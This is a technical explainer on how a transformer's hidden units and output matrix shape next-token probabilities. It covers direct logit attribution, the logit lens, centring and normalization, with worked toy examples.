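# How Output Weights and Hidden Units Shape a Language Model's Next-Token Predictions

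## How a hidden state becomes a next-token distribution

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Qwen3, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (Qwen, 2025). Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that build up one vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at each position in the text. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get one score per token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

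That last step is the easiest place to see how one part of a model affects the prediction, because it is almost entirely linear and each token's score can be split into contributions from separate parts of the model. Much of the information needed to calculate those contributions is in the weights, the numbers set by training. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out that patterns in the weights have an advantage over patterns in the activations (the values a model computes as it runs), because they do not depend on a particular input text and bear on every prediction.

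### The hidden state as a running total

The hidden state begins as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table for the current token. Each layer then computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on each position by itself. With $e$ for the embedding, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ for the attention and feed-forward outputs at depth $l$, the final hidden state is

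$$h = e + \sum_l (a_l + m_l).$$

Many papers call this running total the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses it to split the prediction into contributions from each component. Leaving normalization aside, multiplying each term of the sum by the output matrix gives that component's direct contribution to every score. This excludes indirect effects. A layer's output also feeds the layers after it, and its effects there are counted in those layers' terms.

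The plain sum no longer holds for every model. DeepSeek (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4, which carries several parallel streams in place of one and updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $F_l$ is the layer and $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ are small mixing matrices that the model computes partly from the input. Whatever a layer adds then passes through the $B$ of every later layer. One could still follow a contribution to the end for a given text, by recording the matrices along the way, but the layer's own weights no longer settle it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of such models, notes that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. The methods below assume one too.

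### What a neuron is

A feed-forward layer is itself a sum of small parts. In the classic form, which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, study, the layer takes the normalized hidden state $x$ and computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b).$$

(They also add a second bias vector at the end, which is the same for every input.) The matrix $W_{in}$ turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, $\sigma$ is GeLU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Each entry of the resulting list is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation $n_i$. The layer's output is then

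$$\sum_i n_i\, w_{out}^{(i)},$$

where $w_{out}^{(i)}$, the neuron's output weights, is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state per unit of activation. The input weights and bias determine when the neuron is active; the output weights determine what happens next.

Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for values that come straight after an elementwise nonlinearity. Their reason is that in a purely linear network, one could rotate the intermediate vector, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get the same output, so no coordinate would be special. A nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately generally prevents this, which makes a single entry more likely to mean something by itself. The hidden state doesn't come straight after such a nonlinearity, so there isn't the same reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

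Current models mostly use a gated version. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as

$$n = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x).$$

Swish is a curve similar to GeLU, and the whole arrangement is called SwiGLU. The Llama, OLMo and Qwen3 models use it, while Google's Gemma models use a variant with GeLU in the gate. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses SwiGLU in its baselines, which have the same shapes as Qwen3.5 and OLMo3.

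Gating changes how the output weights can be interpreted. A GeLU activation never falls below about −0.17, so a strongly active neuron in GPT-2 always adds a positive multiple of $w_{out}$. A gated neuron can be strongly active with either sign, because $w_{in}\cdot x$ can be negative while the gate is open, in which case the neuron subtracts its output weights. Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, so the sign of a gated neuron's output weights is meaningful only in relation to its input weights.

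In mixture-of-experts models, each feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The large Qwen3 models have 128 experts per layer and activate 8 for each token, so neurons in the other 120 add nothing at that position.

### The final normalization

Before the output matrix comes one rescaling step, the final normalization. Newer models use RMSNorm, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, write as

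$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert h\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot \gamma.$$

$d$ is the number of coordinates in the hidden state, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant (usually $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$) that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ holds one learned multiplier per coordinate. LayerNorm, the older version used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation instead of their root mean square, and adds a learned vector $\beta$ at the end.

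Most of this normalization can be folded into the output matrix. Multiplying coordinate $j$ by $\gamma_j$ has the same effect as multiplying column $j$ of the matrix by $\gamma_j$, and $\beta$ adds a fixed amount to each token's score. Gurnee and colleagues preprocess their weights this way, as do Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Without this step, the columns of the raw matrix are at the wrong scale. Only the division can't be folded in, because the divisor depends on the whole hidden state. If the divisor is held fixed, the scores are a linear function of $h$. Some neurons act mainly by changing the divisor, and a later section covers them.

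### The output matrix, by row and by column

The output matrix $W_U$ (the unembedding, or LM head) turns the normalized hidden state into scores called logits:

$$z = W_U\,\tilde h.$$

In GPT-2 Small, the output weight matrix has 50,257 rows, one per token, and 768 columns, one per coordinate of the hidden state. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and 768 to 8,192 coordinates. Because the matrix has more rows than columns, the logits cannot all vary independently, which matters when decomposing the matrix.

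Each row of the matrix is the vector $u_t$ of one token $t$. The token's logit is the dot product $u_t\cdot\tilde h$ with the normalized hidden state $\tilde h$, so a token scores high when the hidden state has a large component in the direction of its vector. Reading the matrix by row is natural when one starts from a token and wants to know what would favour it.

The same matrix can also be read by column. Column $j$ has one number for each token in the vocabulary, which is the change in that token's logit when coordinate $j$ of the hidden state rises by one. The logits are the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its coordinate. Neuron analysis uses this second reading because a neuron's output weights are the proportions in which it combines the columns.

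Papers differ in how they lay out the output matrix. Stolfo and colleagues, Guha, and Liu and colleagues give each token a row, as this report does. Ferrando and colleagues give each token a column and write the hidden state as a row vector on the left. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the same layout as Ferrando and colleagues, so a token's logit comes from multiplying the hidden state by "the w-th column", which is a row in this report's layout. Similarly, a neuron's output weights are a column of $W_{out}$ in Stolfo and colleagues and a row in Ferrando and colleagues. A reader can identify the output matrix's layout by checking whether its number of rows or columns equals the vocabulary size.

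Which matrix to examine depends on whether the model ties its embeddings. A tied model uses one matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, while an untied model learns a separate matrix for each. Liu and colleagues found 101 tied and 190 untied models among 291 open repositories. Whether a model is tied depends largely on its size. Qwen ties the embeddings of its dense Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, but not those with 8 billion or more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes tying as still standard in many small and medium models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. GPT-2, which is used in much of the work on single neurons, has tied embeddings.

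In an untied model, the input table cannot substitute for the output matrix. Guha compared each token's two vectors in several such models and found them largely orthogonal. Training also affects the two tables differently. Liu and colleagues explain that when a token is absent from the training text, its input row gets no training signal, so weight decay can shrink it almost to zero. The token's output row still gets a signal at every step because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one. Of 979 sampled tokens with near-zero input vectors, 92% still had output vectors at least 0.3 times the median length.

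A tied matrix serves as both the input and output matrix, but it resembles an output matrix more closely. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied training runs of OLMo-1B by fitting linear maps between their matrices. The tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output vectors and 0.525 with the untied input vectors. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so tying was not the only difference, but a comparison of GPT-Neo and Pythia gave the same ordering (0.637 against 0.507). Reading a tied matrix as an output matrix seems reasonable on this evidence.

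### From logits to probabilities

The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

Adding the same amount $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by the same factor, $e^c$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and $z_s - z_t$ is the logarithm of $p_s/p_t$. A contribution of +3 to one token's logit therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the contributions to the other logits. Adding any fixed vector $v$ to every row of the output matrix also leaves the predictions unchanged, since it shifts every logit by $v\cdot\tilde h$.

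A model with four tokens and two coordinates illustrates all this and is used again in later sections. The tokens are *cup*, *glass*, *bowl* and *the*. The hidden state is (1, 1), and the normalization scale stays at 1, so the hidden state reaches the output matrix unchanged.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | From coordinate 1 | From coordinate 2 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.644 |
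| glass | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.237 |
| bowl | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.032 |

By row, the logit of *cup* is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and likewise for the rest. By column, the four logits come out together:

$$1\cdot(1,1,0,-1) + 1\cdot(1,0,0,0) = (2,1,0,-1).$$

The first coordinate raises *cup* and *glass* and lowers *the*. The second raises only *cup*. The exponentials of the logits are about 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, and dividing each by their total, 11.475, gives the probabilities in the last column of the table. Logits of 12, 11, 10 and 9 would give the same probabilities. A third coordinate with the column (1, 1, 1, 1) could take any value without changing the probabilities, as long as the normalization scale stayed fixed.

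Researchers measure what a component contributes in a running model by ablating it, which means replacing its value with zero, or with its average over many texts, and checking how the output changes. Stolfo and colleagues use the average. For neuron $i$ in the last layer, they add $(\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_{out}^{(i)}$ to the final hidden state, where $\bar n_i$ is the neuron's mean activation. In the toy model, setting the second coordinate of the hidden state to zero gives the hidden state (1, 0) and the logits 1, 1, 0 and −1. *Cup* and *glass* now each have probability 0.399, while *bowl* rises to 0.147 and *the* to 0.054, even though the logits of *glass*, *bowl* and *the* did not change.

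Entropy and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence help to describe such a change. Entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely (1.386 for four tokens). The ablation raises it from 0.948 to 1.173, so the toy model's prediction is less certain. KL divergence, $\sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$, measures how far a distribution $q$ departs from a reference $p$, and it is zero only if the two are identical. With the original prediction as the reference, the divergence after the ablation is 0.121. Entropy can stay the same even when the distribution changes. For example, swapping the original probabilities of *cup* and *the* would leave entropy at 0.948, while the KL divergence would be 1.84.

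## Computing what one neuron adds to every token's logit

Multiplying the output matrix by a neuron's output weights gives the change in each token's logit per unit of the neuron's activation. This list of numbers, $W_U w_{out}$, is the neuron's vocabulary effect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the logits are a linear function of a last-layer neuron's activation, even though the activation is not a linear function of the input.

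Suppose a neuron in the toy model has output weights (1, −1). Its vocabulary effect is the first column of the output matrix minus the second:

$$(1,1,0,-1) - (1,0,0,0) = (0,1,0,-1).$$

When the neuron is active, it raises the logit of *glass*, lowers the logit of *the* by the same amount, and does not change the logits of *cup* and *bowl*.

### The procedure

In a real model the calculation takes a few more steps:

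1. Multiply each column $j$ of the output matrix by $\gamma_j$, the final normalization's learned multiplier for that coordinate.
2. Subtract from each column its average over the vocabulary.
3. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract from the neuron's output weights the average of their own coordinates. If it uses RMSNorm, skip this step.
4. Multiply the matrix by the output weights to get the vocabulary effect.
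5. For a particular input, multiply the vocabulary effect by the neuron's activation and divide by the normalization scale (the standard deviation or root mean square of the hidden state).
6. Sort the tokens and list the top and bottom ones.

Steps 1 to 4 need only the weights. Step 5, which researchers call direct logit attribution, needs a run of the model on some text to record the activation $n$ and the scale $s$. The neuron's contribution to the logit of token $t$ is then

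$$\frac{n}{s}\,(\hat u_t\cdot w_{out}),$$

where $\hat u_t$ is the token's row of the prepared matrix. In the toy model, an activation of 2 with a scale of 1 contributes (0, 2, 0, −2). With a scale of 4, the same activation contributes (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5). If the activation is negative, as it often is in gated models, the top and bottom of the list change places.

### Why each preparation step is allowed

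Step 1 folds the multipliers into the matrix, which leaves the logits unchanged. Skipping it can put the wrong tokens at the top and bottom of the list. If the toy model had multipliers of 1 and 3, the neuron's true effect would be

$$(1,1,0,-1) - 3\,(1,0,0,0) = (-2,1,0,-1).$$

*Cup*, which the raw matrix shows as unaffected, would be the token that the neuron lowers most.

Subtracting the vocabulary average from each column subtracts the same vector from every token's row, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without this step, a neuron can seem to promote every token. For example, if the toy model has the third coordinate described earlier, with the column (1, 1, 1, 1), the raw calculation for a neuron with output weights (1, −1, 5) gives (5, 6, 5, 4), as if the neuron favoured all four tokens. Centring turns the third column into zeros and gives (0, 1, 0, −1), the only part that affects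 the probabilities.

Centring over the vocabulary keeps the tokens in the same order, so the top and bottom lists do not change. It does change the signs and sizes of the values, which matter when judging whether a neuron promotes a token or when comparing neurons. A centred value of +1 means the token gets one more than the average token, where the average counts rare word fragments as much as common words.

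LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the hidden state's coordinates, which removes any part that is equal in all of them. If a neuron adds 0.1 to every coordinate, none of that reaches the logits. A product computed with uncentred output weights would still include it, and because tokens' rows have different sums, the error could reorder the list. RMSNorm does not subtract the average, so this part of the output weights reaches the logits and must be kept.

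TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, folds in the multipliers by default when it loads a model. Anyone who takes the weights directly from a model's files has to do this separately.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

The vocabulary effect is a list of dot products. Cosine similarity, a common alternative, divides each dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The dot product answers how far one unit of activation moves a token's logit. Cosine similarity answers how closely the neuron's output weights point in the direction of the token's vector. For the toy neuron, using the centred matrix, the two measures come out as follows:

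| Token | Centred row | Vocabulary effect | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (0.75, 0.75) | 0 | 0 |
| glass | (0.75, −0.25) | 1 | 0.89 |
| bowl | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0 | 0 |
| the | (−1.25, −0.25) | −1 | −0.55 |

The neuron changes the logits of *glass* and *the* by the same amount. Its direction matches *glass* better, but *the* has a longer vector, which makes up for the poorer match. The dot product is the right measure of the neuron's effect on the prediction, because the softmax works on logits. Cosine similarity is more useful for working out what a direction represents, since it keeps tokens with long vectors from dominating the list.

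Comparing neurons by their dot products can also mislead because the length of the output weights is partly arbitrary. In a gated neuron, doubling $w_{out}$ and halving $w_{in}$ doubles every dot product and halves every activation, so the contributions to the logits stay the same. A neuron with a smaller dot product can also contribute more than one with a larger dot product because it is more active. Multiplying the dot product by the activation, as in step 5, solves both problems. A rougher fix that uses only the weights is to multiply the dot product by some measure of the size of the input weights.

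### Where the method came from

*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, a way to read a model's internals through its output matrix. The method applies the final output step to a hidden state from partway through the model, as if no layers remained, to get a prediction. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense, the middle layers gave plausible guesses, and the later layers came close to the final answer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the prediction partway through was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive".

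If a model were changed to rotate its hidden state at every layer but still compute exactly the same function, the logit lens would produce nonsense. Nostalgebraist's explanation for why the lens works is that each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, and that weight decay during training favours many small changes over a few large ones, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. The lens still misses some information. On a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared under the lens only in the very last layers, so the model must have carried what it needed to copy the word in some other form until then.

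In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of reading to feed-forward layers, splitting each layer's output into the vectors that single neurons contribute. They found that these vectors often promote concepts a person can recognize, and they used the findings to reduce GPT-2's toxicity by almost 50%. This reduction is some evidence that the readings identify something the model uses.

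Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this to all of a transformer's weights, including attention weights and the input weights of neurons. Their "embedding space" has one dimension per vocabulary item, but in *interpreting GPT* the same phrase means the space of hidden states. The method needs an output step that is linear apart from normalization. GPT-2 has one, but Dar and colleagues describe BERT and T5 as having a small nonlinear network before the output matrix.

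Dar and colleagues also tested whether these readings carry information from one model to another. They fine-tuned a model to classify film reviews and translated its weights, through the shared vocabulary, into a second model. In 30% of cases the second model classified reviews with 70% accuracy without any training on the task. Guessing would give about 50%, so the result is modest, but it would be hard to explain if the vocabulary readings were noise.

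Neither early method fully prepared the weights. Nostalgebraist normalized the hidden state for the plots but left out the learned multipliers. Dar and colleagues left out normalization because, they argued, it changes only the size of an update and not its direction. The division changes only the size, but multiplying each coordinate by a different $\gamma_j$ changes the direction too.

### A neuron that promotes " an"

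In early 2023 a team at a 48-hour hackathon found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes the token " an" (the space is part of the token). They had started by asking how GPT-2 predicts whether "a" or "an" comes next. The correct article depends on the word after it, but GPT-2 outputs one token at a time, so it has to output the article first.

The team struggled to find a text that made " an" the top prediction and gave up on GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64% after a passage about picking an apple. When they applied the logit lens between layers, the gap between the logits of " an" and " a" jumped after the feed-forward part of layer 31 (of 36 layers, numbered from 0).

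They then replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made " a" the more likely article, and copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one component at a time. Copying all of layer 31's feed-forward activations restored 49% of the difference in logit gap between the two runs. Copying a single neuron, number 892, restored 50%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing on balance on this text.

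That test does not show how the neuron widens the gap. The neuron could raise the logit for " an", lower the logit for " a", or write something else to the hidden state that a later neuron turns into a higher logit for " an". Its output weights help to distinguish these possibilities. Their dot product with the vector of " an" was far higher than with tokens such as " any" and " had", and the other outliers included variants such as " An" and "an". No other neuron in the model had nearly as high a dot product with " an".

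To see whether this held beyond one passage, the team ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and grouped the positions by the neuron's activation. The higher the activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But the trend was noisy, and " an" was the top prediction only 1,500 times, while it occurred 12,000 times in the text.

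The team also searched the weights for other neurons that each matched a single token. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 looked like a match for " though", but its activation correlated poorly with the prediction of that token because the neuron also promotes " however". They then looked for pairs in which the neuron and the token had a much higher dot product with each other than either had with any other token or neuron. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. The team acknowledged that five pairs chosen from the extreme end don't show how well the dot product works for ordinary neurons. They also found a few strange tokens near the top of many neurons' lists, which they tentatively attributed to hubness, the tendency of some points in high-dimensional data to be close neighbours of many others.

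One reader of the team's write-up asked whether they had picked the choice between " a" and " an" because it gave a clean result. The team replied that it was the first task they had tried, and that they had checked the larger text sample and the output weights because the copying test covers only one pair of passages. Another reader pointed out that " an" can also start a longer word, such as " antagonist", so promoting the token is not quite the same as promoting the article. A third question was why copying the layer restored only 49% of the difference when the logit lens suggested that the layer was responsible for nearly all of it. The team guessed that a later feed-forward layer pushes " a" back up in the lemon run.

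### How common such neurons are

A blogger's survey of Llama-3.2-1B in June 2025 suggests that neurons with a clear set of tokens are a minority. For each neuron, the blogger multiplied the output weights by the output matrix and listed the five tokens with the largest absolute dot products. These are some of the first 20 neurons in layer 13:

| Neuron | Tokens with the largest dot products | Largest value |
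|---|---|---|
| 6 | coming, Coming, Up | 0.312 |
| 14 | det, Det, DET | 0.225 |
| 8 | es, ths, ums, ues, oks | 0.161 |
| 13 | disconnected, connection, connect, 负, disconnect | 0.087 |
| 0 | hazi, unders, Lak, OK, igrants | 0.080 |

Five of the 20 neurons have a largest value above 0.15, and the top tokens for each of these form a recognizable group, such as forms of one word or plural endings. Most of the others look like neuron 0. Even a random direction has five top tokens, so a list of unrelated fragments with low values is very little evidence of what a neuron does. Across the whole model, most neurons with high values are in the later layers.

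The blogger proposed measuring how well a neuron lines up with the vocabulary by its largest dot product. Neuron 13 shows a weakness of this measure, because nearly all its tokens concern connecting and disconnecting, yet its largest value is barely above neuron 0's. The survey was also run with folding and centring switched off, so some of the lists might change with prepared weights. Taking absolute values can also mix tokens that the neuron raises with tokens that it lowers in the same list.

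A neuron can contribute to a precise prediction even if it doesn't raise one token's logit far above the rest. In one analysis of Gemma-2B on an addition problem whose answer was 9, direct logit attribution traced much of the preference for 9 to one feed-forward layer. No single neuron in that layer dominated the prediction. One separated odd digits from even ones, another raised the logit of 7, another lowered it, and two had wave-like effects across the ten digits. Their summed contributions were highest for 9.

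### What the calculation leaves out

Even for a neuron in the last layer, direct logit attribution is exact only if the normalization scale stays fixed, and removing the neuron usually changes the scale. Let $r$ be the final hidden state, $c$ the neuron's contribution to it, and $s$ and $s'$ the scales with and without the neuron. Then the neuron changes the normalized hidden state by

$$\frac{r}{s} - \frac{r-c}{s'} = \frac{c}{s} + (r-c)\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{s'}\right).$$

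Direct logit attribution counts only $c/s$ and leaves out how the neuron rescales what other components wrote. Suppose the toy model uses RMSNorm and the neuron has an activation of 0.5, contributing (0.5, −0.5) to the hidden state (1, 1). Without the neuron, the hidden state would be (0.5, 1.5) and the scale would rise from 1 to 1.118. Direct logit attribution gives (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5), while the true change is (0, 0.55, 0, −0.55) plus 0.21 for *cup*. The neuron's output is orthogonal to the output weights for *cup*, so it raises that logit only by reducing the scale.

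In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect of GPT-2 Small's attention heads on the logit of the correct next token. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In a version of the model they fine-tuned to work with a constant divisor, the error was zero, as the equation implies.

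A single neuron usually contributes much less to the hidden state than an attention head, but this doesn't guarantee a smaller percentage error. When $c$ is small, the missing term shrinks roughly in proportion to $c$, unless the output weights are perpendicular to the hidden state. The error therefore depends more on the direction of the output weights than on their size, and we can't assume the 49% figure applies to neurons.

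For neurons in earlier layers, the calculation also leaves out indirect effects, since later layers may amplify the neuron's output, cancel it or transform it. In the Gemma-2B analysis, the current token's embedding made a large positive contribution to some logits and the first attention layer made an equally large negative one, so either figure alone would be misleading. An early-layer neuron can also have a meaningless list of top tokens but still strongly affect the prediction through other neurons. Measuring that effect requires intervening in the model as it runs.

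## Turning logit contributions into changes in probability

A neuron can raise a token's logit and still make that token less likely, because the softmax divides the exponential of each token's logit by the total for all tokens, and the neuron changes that total too. Geva and colleagues treated the total as constant. Under this simplification, a neuron's contribution raises a token's probability whenever it has a positive dot product with the token's vector.

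Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, show that a token's probability can fall even when its logit rises. Their example has four tokens with logits 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Adding 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.53, so only the first token's probability rises. Adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 instead gives the same probabilities.

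### The rule for small changes

Let $\delta_t$ be the change that a neuron makes to the logit of token $t$, with its activation and the normalization scale included. The new probability is

$$p'_t = \frac{p_t\,e^{\delta_t}}{\sum_s p_s\,e^{\delta_s}}.$$

When the changes are small, $e^{\delta_t}$ is close to $1+\delta_t$, so the denominator is close to $1+m$, where $m=\sum_s p_s\delta_s$ is the average logit change with each token weighted by its probability. Dividing $1+\delta_t$ by $1+m$ and dropping the products of small terms leaves

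$$\Delta p_t \approx p_t\,(\delta_t - m).$$

A token gains probability if its logit rises by more than this weighted average, and loses probability if it rises by less. Because the change is multiplied by $p_t$, the probability of a very unlikely token barely changes in either case.

The same rule often appears in matrix form as $\Delta p \approx (\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)\,\delta$. *VERPO* (2026) calls this matrix the categorical Fisher matrix. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves that multiplying it by a vector of ones gives zero. Under this rule, as under the softmax itself, adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged.

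The centring step subtracts the vocabulary average, which counts every token equally, while the weighted average $m$ depends almost entirely on the few tokens that are plausible in the current context. A token with a positive centred value can therefore lose probability, and a neuron can make the same token more likely in one text and less likely in another.

For example, suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logits of *cup*, *glass* and *bowl* in the toy model and nothing to the logit of *the*. The three containers already have 97% of the probability, so $m$ is 0.97 and their probabilities can rise only slightly. *Cup* goes from 0.644 to 0.657. The neuron looks like one that promotes containers, but the largest relative change is to *the*, which falls from 0.032 to 0.012.

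A list of top tokens still ranks tokens correctly by the factor their probabilities change by, because the neuron multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\delta_t}$ and normalization then divides them all by the same number. Unless the neuron changes all the logits equally, the first token in the list always gains probability and the last always loses it. The weights alone don't determine where in the list the gains stop and the losses begin.

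### The toy neuron, worked through

The neuron from the previous section, with output weights (1, −1), adds (0, 1, 0, −1) to the logits when its activation is 1. If the normalization scale stays at 1, the logits go from (2, 1, 0, −1) to (2, 2, 0, −2). The average logit change, weighted by the original probabilities, is 0.237 − 0.032 = 0.205.

| Token | Logit change | Probability before | Probability after | True change | First-order estimate |
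|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0 | 0.644 | 0.464 | −0.180 | −0.132 |
| glass | 1 | 0.237 | 0.464 | +0.227 | +0.188 |
| bowl | 0 | 0.087 | 0.063 | −0.024 | −0.018 |
| the | −1 | 0.032 | 0.009 | −0.024 | −0.039 |

The probability of *cup* falls by 0.18, more than that of any other token, although the neuron doesn't change its logit. If the activation were −1, as it could be in a gated model, the probability of *cup* would rise to 0.711, again with no change to its logit.

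The estimate for *cup* is about a quarter too small because the rule uses the probabilities from before the change. As *glass* gains probability, its weight in the average increases, which raises the average from 0.205 to 0.456. *Cup* therefore loses probability faster as the activation grows. The estimate for *the* is worse, since subtracting 0.039 from 0.032 would give a negative probability. At a tenth of the activation, the estimate for *cup* is closer, at −0.0132 compared with a true change of −0.0138.

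Logarithms make it easier to see what is missing. The exact change in a token's log-probability is

$$\ln p'_t - \ln p_t = \delta_t - L,\qquad L=\ln\sum_s p_s\,e^{\delta_s}.$$

A token therefore gains probability when its logit change is above $L$, which is 0.327 for the toy neuron, and loses probability when it is below $L$. The first-order rule uses the weighted average $m$ instead of $L$. Since $L$ is never below $m$, the rule can wrongly predict a gain for a token whose logit change is just above $m$. The next term of the expansion in *JuDi* (2026) is half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. Adding it to $m$ gives 0.318 and changes the estimate for *cup* to −0.176.

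With a real model, you rarely need the first-order approximation to calculate how a last-layer neuron changes token probabilities, because the exact formula requires only the model's probabilities and the neuron's logit changes. The approximation is more useful for understanding why a token's probability changed.

The rule also applies to unintended gains. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the hidden state of Gemma-3-4B that was meant to change verbs to the third person. After text ending in "to build and", it should have moved probability from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains". Partway through, much of the probability went to "to" instead. Under the rule, the vector may have raised the logit of "to", or it may have lowered the logits of the verbs that held the probability, which would make "to" more probable even if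 its own logit didn't change.

### Log-odds between two tokens

The denominator cancels when we compare two tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, called the log-odds, equals the difference between their logits. A neuron therefore changes the log-odds of $t$ against $s$ by exactly $\delta_t-\delta_s$, no matter how large the change is or what happens to the rest of the vocabulary. The toy neuron raises the log-odds of *glass* against *cup* from −1 to 0, which makes the two tokens equally likely.

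The neuron changes the log-odds by the same amount in every context where its activation and the normalization scale are the same, but its effect on the outcome depends on how far apart the two tokens' logits already were. If *cup* had led *glass* by 5 logits, the same contribution would have reduced the lead to 4. If *cup* had led by half a logit, *glass* would have become the more likely of the two.

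Probabilities hide this regularity. If a neuron adds 2 to one token's logit and leaves the others alone, the token's odds against everything else are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The change in probability depends on where the token started:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | +0.6 |
| 26.9% | 73.1% | +46.2 |
| 50% | 88.1% | +38.1 |
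| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point with changes of 1 and 40 percentage points. They argue that logits are the more natural unit for a transformer's components, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but not to a probability.

### Two measures of the whole change

Log-odds compare only two tokens. To summarize a change to the entire prediction, one can combine the changes in log-odds for all pairs of tokens, and the result depends on how much weight each pair gets. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) describes two ways to combine the changes.

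The logit distance $D$ is the squared length of the change in the logits after centring. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $\bar\delta$ for the plain average of the logit changes,

$$D=\sum_t(\delta_t-\bar\delta)^2=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{s<t}(\delta_s-\delta_t)^2.$$

The Fisher term $F$ is half the probability-weighted variance:

$$F=\frac12\sum_t p_t(\delta_t-m)^2=\frac12\sum_{s<t}p_s\,p_t\,(\delta_s-\delta_t)^2.$$

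$D$ weights every pair of tokens equally. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 11.5 billion pairs, and in nearly all of them neither token has a real chance of coming next. $F$ weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it depends mainly on the tokens most likely to come next.

In Xu's example, the model has to continue "She poured the milk into the" and splits its prediction evenly between *cup* and *glass*. Raising one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other by $\epsilon$ gives

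$$D=\epsilon^2+\epsilon^2=2\epsilon^2,\qquad F=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\epsilon^2+\tfrac12\epsilon^2\right)=\tfrac12\epsilon^2.$$

If the same change applied to two tokens that each had a probability of one in a million, $D$ would still be $2\epsilon^2$, but $F$ would be 500,000 times smaller, at about $10^{-6}\epsilon^2$.

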